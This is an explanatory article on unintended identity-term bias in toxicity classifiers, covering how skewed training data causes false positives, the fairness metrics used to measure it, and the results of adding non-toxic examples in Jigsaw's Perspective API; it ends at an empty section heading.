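# Rebalancing training data to reduce unintended bias in text classifiers

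## How imbalanced training data makes a classifier misjudge identity terms

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use these classifiers to remove comments or flag them for human moderators, and researchers use them to measure online abuse. Developers train them on large collections of comments that people have labelled by hand. In many of these collections, the names of some social groups appear much more often in insults than in ordinary conversation, so a classifier trained on them tends to give high scores to harmless sentences that name those groups. Rebalancing methods try to reduce this bias by changing the training data, or how much each example counts in training, without changing the model's design.

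Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that their baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, though the sentences differ by one word and neither is an insult. The model was a convolutional neural network, which picks up on short runs of words. It was trained on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and quarrel. The model learned to associate "gay" with toxicity from these comments, not from a rule someone wrote.

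### How training works

To build training data for *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million Wikipedia talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015. For a small subset, they paid at least ten crowd workers per comment to judge whether it contained a personal attack, and used the majority judgement as the label. A sister collection, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, holds the same kind of judgements about toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion.

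The model gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to lower the average loss over the whole collection. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a score of *p* is −ln(*p*) if the text is toxic and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is non-toxic. A non-toxic comment with a score of 0.02 therefore adds about 0.02 to the total, while one with a score of 0.98 adds about 3.9. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot, but only when they are made on texts in the collection. If the collection has hardly any non-toxic sentences about gay people, high scores for such sentences barely raise the average loss.

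To act on a score, a website picks a threshold and treats every text above it as toxic. A false positive is a non-toxic text that scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic texts that do. A false negative is a toxic text that scores below the threshold, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic texts that do. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. To judge a model without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

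The early Wikipedia models looked very good by overall AUC. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, report an average AUC of 0.960 for their baseline toxicity model, but they had noticed unreasonably high scores for sentences like "I am a gay man". Comments that contain "gay" make up about half a percent of the data, so a classifier can misjudge many of them with little effect on its overall AUC.

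### The imbalance in the Wikipedia comments

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted how often comments with particular identity terms (words that name a demographic group) are labeled toxic in the Wikipedia data. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Term in the comment | Comments | Share toxic | Non-toxic comments, roughly |
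|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 370 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 130 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 90 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 220 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 980 |
| all comments | 159,686 | 9.6% | 144,300 |

The word "gay" appears in about 3.2% of the toxic comments and 0.26% of the non-toxic ones, a roughly twelvefold difference. Suppose a classifier could use only the presence or absence of that word. To minimise cross-entropy, it would give every comment containing the word a score of 0.574, the share of those comments that are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, all of the roughly 370 non-toxic comments containing the word would be false positives.

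Convolutional networks can use context, but this one didn't learn to distinguish "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description. Dixon and colleagues attribute this to too few examples. Learning the distinction lowers the loss on only a few hundred comments out of 160,000, while treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity is a simple rule that is right more often than not. Dixon and colleagues also found that toxic comments tend to be short and that their models were sensitive to length. That may have made things worse for a four-word sentence like "Some people are gay", but length alone can't explain the error, because "Some people are straight" is just as short and scored 0.02.

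The skew does not affect every identity term. Dixon and colleagues found that "queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall, but "atheist" and "feminist" were about equally frequent in both, and "bisexual" was rarer in the toxic ones. Some of the figures are also hard to interpret, because words like "black" and "blind" have many uses unrelated to people, and the counts include them all.

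### Why the collections are skewed

Internet users use "gay" as a term of abuse but don't use "straight" that way, so any representative sample of comments will show some difference between the two words. The way researchers collect the data makes that difference much larger.

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of Twitter posts are abusive. With a purely random sample, dataset creators would have to pay people to label thousands of harmless posts to get a handful of abusive ones. None of the six datasets the paper examined was purely random. Some creators started with a random sample and added material that was likely to be abusive. Others searched for keywords or topics from the start, so their choice of words determined what the dataset was about.

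The Wikipedia personal-attack data is a milder case, a random sample topped up with comments from blocked users. Wulczyn and colleagues started with 37,611 random comments, of which 0.9% were attacks. They added 78,126 comments that users blocked for attacking others had written around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. More than 97% of the attacks therefore came from blocked users, so a model learns about abuse mostly from the words people use in the middle of a fight.

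Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, used an automatic method to sort the Wikipedia comments by topic. They found that 58% of the harmless comments were about Wikipedia business, such as sources, deletions and page formatting. Only 18% fell under the topics dominated by identity groups or offensive words, compared with 28% of the harmless tweets in a Twitter collection. These figures are rough because the method assigns one topic per comment and the researchers grouped the topics by hand. Still, they suggest that the Wikipedia data is short of ordinary conversation about groups of people, the material that would teach a classifier that such conversation is harmless.

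Keyword sampling produces more extreme results. In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues studied, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Another, a widely used set of tweets, contained so many sexist remarks about women as football commentators that "football" and "sport" occurred almost only in abusive tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged that at most 5% were.

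This second case involves no prejudice about football, so it shows that a classifier will treat any word as evidence of abuse if the collection has too few harmless uses of it. Ordinary testing will not reveal the fault, because the test comments usually come from the same collection and the same shortcut works on them. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 such topic words from the tweets, the classifier's F1 score (which combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that are flagged) fell from 80.5 to 74.7, because some of its apparent skill had depended on how the dataset was put together.

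### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

Every toxicity classifier is meant to treat toxic texts differently from others, so Dixon and colleagues speak of *unintended* bias, which a model has when it performs better on comments about some groups than on comments about others. In practice they consider only comments that contain particular identity terms, because a program can find those automatically. This misses comments that discuss a group without using any of the listed terms.

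"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" distinguishes unintended bias in a model from unfairness, which concerns how the model's use affects people. Suppose a model gives comments containing the word "gay" scores that are too high. If a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people will find it harder to write about gay life there. If the website instead uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, and publishes each comment after review, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner, and people who wrote about something else will be at a disadvantage. If it publishes the whole batch at once, the bias may not harm any author.

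So measuring a model's bias doesn't show how much harm the model does, and the same reduction in bias can matter a lot on one site and very little on another. Of these uses, deletion without human review is the most worrying when a classifier overreacts to identity terms. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the Google subsidiary Jigsaw advised against fully automating moderation with its scoring service, Perspective API, though sites with few resources could still set a threshold and delete any text that scored above it.

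### Groups mentioned and groups who write

Bias about the groups a text mentions is different from bias against the groups who write it. The two often coincide, since gay people are more likely than others to write "I am a gay man", but a model can have either without the other. Dixon and colleagues considered only the content of comments because demographic information about authors is usually unavailable.

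Research on bias against a text's author has mostly concerned African American English. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, summarises experiments in which classifiers trained on either of two Twitter datasets wrongly flagged tweets in language associated with Black users more often than other tweets. The labels themselves may be biased, since annotators in related work were more likely to call a tweet non-toxic once they knew the author's dialect or race. A tweet in this dialect need not name any group, so adding harmless sentences containing the word "black" to the training data would not obviously help its author.

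Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, fall under both headings. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged each post. None of the models agreed reliably with those judgements, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

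### The problem in newer systems

Most experiments on rebalancing date from before 2025 and used small networks, but the original problem was still present in commercial services in 2024, when Hartmann and colleagues tested five of them, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They estimated how much each word contributed to false positives on two test sets. For four services, "gay" was among the five strongest contributors on at least one set, and for Amazon's, "homosexuality" was. The researchers suspect skewed training data, which is plausible, but they could not check because they could only query the services from outside.

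Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Platforms are turning to large language models instead, often with the moderation policy written in the prompt, so a moderator can revise it without changing the training data.

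These models also flag harmless comments, but the pattern is less tied to single words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, found that roughly half of the false positives of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, contained no offensive term. Larger models made fewer such errors overall, but GPT-4 Turbo's false positives were more strongly associated with topics such as politics than those of two weaker models. Balancing identity terms is poorly suited to correcting errors of this kind. It remains relevant wherever someone trains or fine-tunes a model on labelled comments, including some of the new moderation models.

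### Four ways to rebalance

Developers can correct the imbalance in labelled training comments in four ways. Data supplementation adds new non-toxic texts that contain the affected identity terms, such as sentences from Wikipedia articles. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training texts with one identity term swapped for another and the label kept, so that "gay" and "straight" appear in the same sentences with the same labels. Resampling duplicates or discards existing comments until the toxic share is similar across groups. Instance weighting leaves the comments unchanged but multiplies each one's loss by a weight, so that a mistake on one of those 370 harmless comments containing "gay" adds more to the total loss.

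## How differences between groups are measured

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on part of the labelled collection and counting its errors on the rest. Dixon and colleagues held back 31,866 of the 159,686 Wikipedia comments for testing, about a fifth. That fifth should contain roughly 74 of the 370 non-toxic comments with the word "gay". Flagging all 74 as toxic would raise the classifier's false positive rate on the whole test set by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because the set has nearly 29,000 non-toxic comments.

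The held-out comments have the same skew as the training comments, so a classifier scores better on them if it uses identity terms to predict the label. To detect this bias, researchers need test texts in which the identity term is unrelated to the label.

### Template sentences and equality differences

Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence patterns with a blank and filled it with each identity term in turn. One pattern gives non-toxic sentences such as "gay people are just like everyone else" and "Muslim people are just like everyone else". Another ends in "people are gross and universally terrible", which is toxic whichever term is used. The test set has about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with roughly 1,500 for each of 50 terms. Every term goes through the same patterns, so if a model makes more mistakes on sentences with "gay" than on those with "straight", the word itself is the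 cause.

To turn scores into decisions, the researchers chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on the ordinary test set. They then added up how far each term's error rate lay from the overall rate. For false positives, this sum is the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all terms *t*

The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum, but with false negative rates. Here is an invented example with three terms, each with 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic sentences.

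| Term | FPR | Gap from overall FPR | FNR | Gap from overall FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Muslim | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| straight | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| all three | 0.20 | **FPED = 0.40** | 0.08 | **FNED = 0.16** |

The sum doesn't show the direction of each difference. "Straight" adds 0.15 to the FPED because the model flags it less often than usual, and the total of 0.40 alone doesn't show which group the model treats badly. The total also grows with the number of terms, so FPEDs are comparable only if they come from lists of the same length.

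The scale of these scores can also differ between papers. Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their untreated model, but a single model can't score above 50 with 50 terms, since each gap is at most 1. Zhang and colleagues give the same result as 7.413, and the two papers' FNEDs, 36.73 and 3.673, also differ by a factor of ten. Dixon and colleagues trained each model ten times, so they probably summed the ten runs, and Zhang and colleagues averaged them. This is inferred from the numbers. If it is right, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average.

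### Pinned AUC and its successors

Equality differences depend on the threshold, and a website may choose a different one or use the scores only to sort comments. Computing the AUC separately for each term doesn't require a threshold, but it misses the most common kind of bias. If a model adds 0.3 to the score of every sentence that contains "gay", the order of those sentences stays the same, so the AUC for "gay" doesn't change. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated model that gave much higher scores to any comment containing one of three terms. The AUC was 0.93 for each term separately and 0.79 for all the comments together.

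Their solution was the *pinned AUC*. For each term, they mixed texts containing the term with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and computed the AUC of the mixture. In the simulation, the pinned AUC was 0.79 for the affected term and 0.84 for the other two.

Pinned AUC can change even when the model does not, a flaw the same team described about a year later. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model after deleting a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template set. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, wrongly suggesting that the model had become less biased.

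Pinned AUC is calculated on a mixture of a group's own texts and texts from the whole set. Both sources contain toxic and non-toxic texts, which makes four kinds of toxic/non-toxic pair. Pinned AUC is the average of the AUCs for these four kinds, each weighted by its number of pairs. One model did worst on pairs of a harmless "gay" sentence and a toxic sentence from the whole set. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the test data cuts those pairs from a quarter of the total to about 17%, which raises the average. Pinned AUC is therefore reliable for comparing groups only when every group has the same share of toxic texts. This is true of the template sentences but almost never of real comments.

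In the companion paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting three of the AUCs separately. "Background" here means the texts outside the group.

| Metric | Non-toxic texts from | Toxic texts from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The model can't tell toxic from harmless texts about the group |
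| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group | the background | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

For the word "homosexual", the first Perspective model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It could separate toxic sentences from harmless ones when both contained the word. But a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A threshold that worked for other texts would therefore have produced too many false positives among sentences containing "homosexual".

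These three numbers don't change systematically when a group has more or fewer toxic texts, because the texts on each side of the comparison always come from one source. But they miss shifts too small to put harmless texts above toxic ones. To detect those, Borkan and colleagues added the *average equality gap*, which is the probability that a random harmless text about the group outscores a random harmless background text, minus one half. A matching version compares toxic texts. For "queer", the BPSN AUC was 0.99, which looks fine, but the gap was 0.28, meaning that harmless sentences with "queer" outscored other harmless sentences in about 78% of comparisons. This might not matter to a site that deletes only the highest-scoring comments, but it would matter to one that sorts its whole review queue by score.

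### Real comments with identity labels

The same paper introduced a collection of about 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels, now usually called Civil Comments after the platform they came from. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnicities and disabilities the comment refers to. People can recognise a reference even when it contains none of the usual identity terms, for example in a remark about same-sex marriage or about not believing in a god.

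| Group mentioned | Comments | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| female | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| all comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |

The skew remains, but it is milder than the 57% for "gay" on Wikipedia, and there are far more harmless examples. These figures count comments that refer to a group, not ones that contain a particular word, so the two collections aren't strictly comparable. The comments labeled for identity aren't a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to select some that were likely to mention a group, so that workers would see such comments often enough.

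Borkan and colleagues also used the collection to check the templates against real text. They ran two versions of the Perspective model on both and found lower AUCs and larger differences between groups on the real comments. The groups with the worst results on the templates were also among the worst on real comments. These results support using templates to find the worst-affected groups, but not to estimate how large the problem is. In the older version of the model, the bias was stronger in comments of under 100 characters, where a single word makes up more of the text.

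### Swapping the term in a given text

Another approach is to change only the identity term in a text and measure how much the score changes. Garg and colleagues call the average change the *counterfactual token fairness gap*. For a text *x* and a model *f*, the gap is the mean of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all versions *x′* with a different identity term. The gap for a test set is the mean over its texts.

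Their untreated model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. It gave the same sentence 0.02 with "straight", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim". If those were the only swaps, the gap for the first sentence would be the average of the score differences (0.96, 0.70 and 0.52), or about 0.73. The average gap was 0.14 over the non-toxic comments in a private dataset from another forum. The researchers used only comments of about ten words or fewer, because swaps in longer texts more often produce nonsense.

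This metric doesn't need toxicity labels or a threshold, but it assumes that swapping one identity term for another shouldn't change the classifier's answer. That assumption is usually reasonable for harmless sentences but often wrong for insults. For example, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes the insult.

Neither a small gap nor equal error rates guarantees the other. Suppose comments about one religion mostly concern food and comments about another mostly concern terrorism. A model that ignores the names of both religions has a gap of zero, but it may still flag far more harmless comments about the second, because words about terrorism raise the score. Conversely, a model could classify every real comment correctly and still change its answer when someone swaps the names.

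Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates between groups on collected texts assumes that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. Swapping avoids the second assumption, so they supplemented their group error rates for commercial services with swaps in 34 neutral sentence pairs.

Researchers can also make swaps in ordinary comments. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a "he" or "she" with the names of controversial public figures. For a typical comment, the highest and lowest toxicity scores across the names differed by 0.10 to 0.12. Because many comments score close to any given threshold, swapping in a name changed roughly 10% to 40% of the set of flagged comments, depending on the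 threshold. An average score gap can therefore understate how many decisions would change.

### Equal opportunity, the worst group and the distance to the optimum

Fairness research outside toxicity detection has supplied three more measures. The first is the true positive rate (TPR) gap, the difference between groups in the share of positive cases that the model gets right. It comes from a criterion called *equal opportunity*, which requires the TPR to be the same for every group. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) explain in *Balancing out Bias* that the criterion assumes the positive label is an advantage, such as getting a job or a loan.

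The TPR gap is harder to apply to toxicity. If "toxic" is the positive label, the TPR is 1 − FNR, and a gap means that the classifier protects some groups from abuse less well than others. In the invented example above, the TPR is 0.98 for "gay" and 0.84 for "straight", a gap of 0.14 in favour of "gay". This gap leaves out false positives, which are the larger problem. For tasks with two labels, Han and colleagues therefore combine the gaps for both labels by taking the square root of the average of their squares. In the example, the gaps are 0.14 and 0.35, and the combined figure is about 0.27.

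*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any cell when the test set is split by both group and label. In the invented example, which has six cells, the lowest is 60%, for harmless sentences with "gay", compared with 86% overall. This measure is hard to misread, but it can be very noisy on real data. If the worst cell has only 20 comments, a single changed decision moves the result by five percentage points.

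Treatments often reduce a gap but lose some accuracy, so Han and colleagues also combine the two in a single figure, the *distance to the optimum* (DTO). They convert the gap to a fairness score of 1 − gap, divide accuracy and fairness each by the best value among the compared models, and measure the straight-line distance to the point (1, 1). A lower DTO is better. One of their models for classifying tweets had an accuracy of 74.5% and a fairness of 81.5%, while the best values were 74.9% and 92.9%. Dividing gives 0.995 and 0.877, so the DTO is 0.123.

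A model's DTO depends on which other models it is compared with, because the best values come from the models in the comparison. In *Balancing out Bias*, the standard model for classifying biographies has the same accuracy (82.3%) and gap (16.0 points) in two comparisons, but its DTO is 0.093 in one and 0.110 in the other, which includes a fairer model. DTOs from different papers can't be compared.

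### How a useless model can score well

Zhang and colleagues note that a model that gives every text the same answer has an FPED and an FNED of 0. If it flags everything, its false positive rate is 1 overall and for every term, so there are no gaps to add up. The counterfactual gap and the TPR gap are also 0. The pinned AUC is 0.5 for every term, so it doesn't differ between terms either, although the low value would show that the model performs poorly.

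Even the DTO, which includes accuracy, can favor a useless model. Suppose 9.6% of the test comments are toxic, as on Wikipedia. A model that never flags anything is 90.4% accurate and has no gap. When it is compared with a useful model that has 95% accuracy and a gap of 0.10, its DTO is about 0.05 and the useful model's is 0.10, so the useless model ranks higher. Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem, because the useless model gets every toxic comment wrong and scores 0.

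Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's moderation service on 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and it flagged 385. A service that flagged nearly all texts about every group would have nearly perfect equality differences (FPED and FNED) despite its many false positives, so Zhang and colleagues also report the AUC on both the ordinary test set and the templates.

### Whether template results hold for real text

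Templates are much easier to classify than real comments. A recurrent network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Civil Comments had an AUC of 0.928 on ordinary test comments and 0.993 on the templates. A model can therefore classify the templates almost perfectly and still make many mistakes on longer or less direct text.

Template tests can also overstate the benefit of a treatment that uses the same word list. Garg and colleagues treated 35 terms and held back 12 others. Replacing every treated term with one neutral placeholder necessarily reduced the counterfactual gap for those terms to zero, but the gap for the held-back terms only fell from 0.091 to 0.090. A template test with only the treated terms would have shown no remaining gap.

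Recent work shows that templates can still reveal bias in large language models if the comparison is fair. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck, a published suite of short test cases for hate speech detection. They selected 421 templates that the suite fills in identically for seven groups and tested four language models on them. For each group, they compared the error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates.

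All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases) above 0.95 on the full suite. But two of them missed hateful statements about women 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. One model classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but not the same sentence about women.

The difference in false positives came partly from the test suite itself, which includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. One model flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people. On the templates common to all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. Writing artificial sentences from templates therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced set.

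Wang and Song did not test whether the same gaps appear in real posts. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) provides a little evidence, for a classifier built on a language model that converts text into numbers. The classifier gave "Jews are stupid" a score of 0.69 and "White people are stupid" 0.53, and also tended to flag harmless real tweets about Jewish people. The two results agree, but one group and a few sentences are too little to show that templates predict errors on real posts. The comparison by Borkan and colleagues is still better evidence, although it used models from before 2020.

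Results also vary between collections of real text. Hartmann and colleagues computed pinned AUCs for OpenAI's moderation service on several collections, after balancing toxic and non-toxic texts within each group. For texts about LGBTQIA+ people, the pinned AUC was 72% on Civil Comments, the lowest of eight groups, but 95% on HateXplain, another collection of human-written posts, where it was the highest of six. A ranking of groups from one test set, artificial or real, may not hold for the comments a particular website receives.

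## Adding non-toxic examples that contain identity terms

If a classifier overreacts to "gay" because its training data has too few harmless comments with the word, the most direct remedy is to add more of them. Dixon and colleagues tried this in 2017 on the Wikipedia talk-page comments. The original comments and their labels stay as they are, and everything added is harmless text. The researchers worked in four steps:

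1. They wrote a list of 51 common identity terms by hand.
2. They compared how often each term occurred in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Homosexual" was four times as frequent in the toxic ones, and "transgender" and "Muslim" were twice as frequent, but "black" was only slightly more frequent (0.7% against 0.6%).
3. They sorted the comments into buckets by length. For the most skewed terms, they worked out how many harmless texts each bucket needed before comments with the term would be toxic no more often than other comments of that length.
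4. They filled the gaps with passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the term, and labelled them all non-toxic without reading them.

The fourth step makes the method cheap. Finding more harmless talk-page comments about gay people would have meant paying for a lot of labelling, and there might not have been enough of them, since their scarcity caused the bias. Articles are plentiful and rarely abusive. The researchers labelled 1,000 texts to check that they were non-toxic, and 99.5% were. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 passages they added would have the wrong label.

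### How many texts the word "gay" needs

By the 2020 count of Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 868 of the Wikipedia comments contain "gay", about 498 of them toxic and 370 non-toxic. Leaving length aside for now, suppose the aim is to bring the toxic share down to the 9.6% of the whole collection. With *T* toxic comments, *N* non-toxic ones and a target share *p*, the number of harmless texts to add is

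*T*(1 − *p*)/*p* − *N*

For "gay", the number of non-toxic comments to add is 498 × 0.904/0.096 − 370, or about 4,320. After this addition, a classifier that could use only the presence of the word would score comments containing it at 0.096 instead of 0.574.

The result depends heavily on the target:

| Target toxic share for "gay" | Harmless texts to add |
|---|---|
| 50% | 128 |
| 30% | 792 |
| 20% | 1,622 |
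| 9.6% | 4,320 |
| 5% | 9,092 |

The researchers set aside a fifth of the comments for testing, so the training set would need only about 3,460 of the 4,320. That is about three quarters of the 4,620 passages they added for all terms. They give no breakdown by term, but this estimate suggests that most of the added passages were for this one word.

Length matters because toxic comments tend to be short and convolutional networks are sensitive to length. Suppose that 400 of the 868 comments with "gay" are short and 320 of those are toxic, while 178 of the 468 long ones are toxic. (These figures are invented, but they add up to the real totals.) Adding 4,320 long article paragraphs would lower the toxic share to 9.6% overall, but 80% of the short comments with "gay" would still be toxic. The network could learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity only in short texts, and "I am a gay man"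 would still get a high score.

Now suppose that 20% of short comments and 5% of long comments in the collection are toxic. Filling each bucket separately takes 1,200 short texts and 3,092 long ones. The total is almost the same as before, but more than a quarter of the added texts are now short, the length at which the network is most likely to make mistakes.

### What the experiment found

Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the same convolutional network, ten times each. The baseline used the 127,820 training comments. The treated version added the 4,620 chosen passages. The control instead added 4,620 passages drawn at random from Wikipedia articles, to check whether any improvement came simply from having more data.

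| Measure | Baseline | Treated | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference (FPED) | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference (FNED) | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Differences in pinned AUC, summed over terms | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

The last three rows are sums of the differences between identity terms, so lower is better. The FPED fell by 29%, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the bias in place. If the sums cover all ten training runs, as seems likely, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

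Adding the examples lowered AUC only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.959, which means one more wrongly ordered pair of comments in a thousand. The control did slightly worse than the baseline on every measure. These differences may be due to chance, since the researchers did not test them for significance, but the control gives no sign that extra article text helps by itself.

Differences in missed toxicity (the FNED) shrank less, by 16%. A smaller improvement is expected, because the new passages contain no insults and can't help the model recognise more of them. Adding them could have made the model start to miss insults against gay people, but the FNED would probably have risen if that had happened. One likely reason it fell is that the untreated model flagged almost everything containing words like "gay", so it missed unusually few insults containing them. Lower scores would bring the miss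 rates for those terms closer to the average. More harmless text wouldn't help the model catch insults containing the terms for which it missed unusually many, so their part of the FNED would remain.

### The settings a developer has to choose

Supplementation needs no change to the model or the training procedure, but it does involve several decisions about the data.

| Setting | Choice in the 2017 experiment | What it affects |
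|---|---|---|
| Term list | 51 terms, with additions only for the most skewed | Which groups benefit |
| Target share | The toxic share of all comments of similar length | How many texts each term needs |
| Bucket width | Not stated | How closely the new texts match the lengths of the toxic ones |
| Source | Wikipedia articles | Style, and how many labels are wrong |
| Amount | 4,620 texts, or 3.6% of the original training set | Follows from the other choices, unless suitable text runs out |

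At a target of 9.6%, each toxic comment in a bucket requires about nine non-toxic ones. If a developer splits the 868 comments with "gay" into many narrow buckets, a few more or fewer toxic comments can change the number of non-toxic texts a bucket needs by dozens. Wider buckets make this number more stable, but they again mix short texts with long ones.

Searching for listed terms returns some irrelevant text when a term has several meanings. A search for "black" in Wikipedia will find articles about black holes and black-and-white films, which do little to teach a model that ordinary sentences about Black people are harmless. Dixon and colleagues mention "white" and "black" as terms that a method based on single words handles poorly.

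If an existing toxicity classifier has the same bias, using it to screen the new texts before labelling them non-toxic would be a mistake, because it would throw out the harmless sentences that the new model most needs. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem on a larger scale. They argue that when developers of language models used Perspective API to filter their training text, the filtering removed a disproportionate amount of LGBTQIA+ content.

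### The method in Perspective API

Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, which later used their method in Perspective API. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides, Vasserman reports that an untreated model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46.

Borkan and colleagues compared the first public version of the toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw built with supplementation. The table gives their results on the template sentences. A low BPSN AUC, or an average equality gap well above 0 (the maximum is 0.5), means harmless sentences with the term score too high.

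| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Equality gap, @1 | Equality gap, @6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

For the worst-affected words, the BPSN AUC improved greatly but the equality gap hardly improved, and for "bisexual" and "queer" the gap grew. In the newer version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than other harmless sentences in about 97% of comparisons, but it usually scored lower than toxic sentences. Sites that delete high-scoring comments therefore benefited more than sites that sort their review queue by score.

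The results on real comments were weaker, and Vasserman described them as "mixed" in her slides. Borkan and colleagues found improvements for most groups among comments of under 100 characters, but little change across comments of all lengths. The older version gave harmless short comments about gay people almost the same range of scores as toxic ones, while the newer version gave the harmless ones lower scores.

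Jigsaw's training data is proprietary, and other things may have changed between the two versions, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the added examples were responsible for the improvement. The pattern of the improvements is better evidence. Scores improved at short lengths, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Scores for groups without any additions, such as Black and Asian people, did not improve on the short comments. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) also credit Jigsaw's mitigation work for the more even results of TOXICITY@5 on template sentences, though they warn that such sentences cover only a narrow range of comments.

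Jigsaw later retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a record of changes, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit lasted. Hartmann and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found that Perspective still flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs disproportionately often, which suggests that adding non-toxic examples had not solved the problem.

### Does article text teach the model about style?

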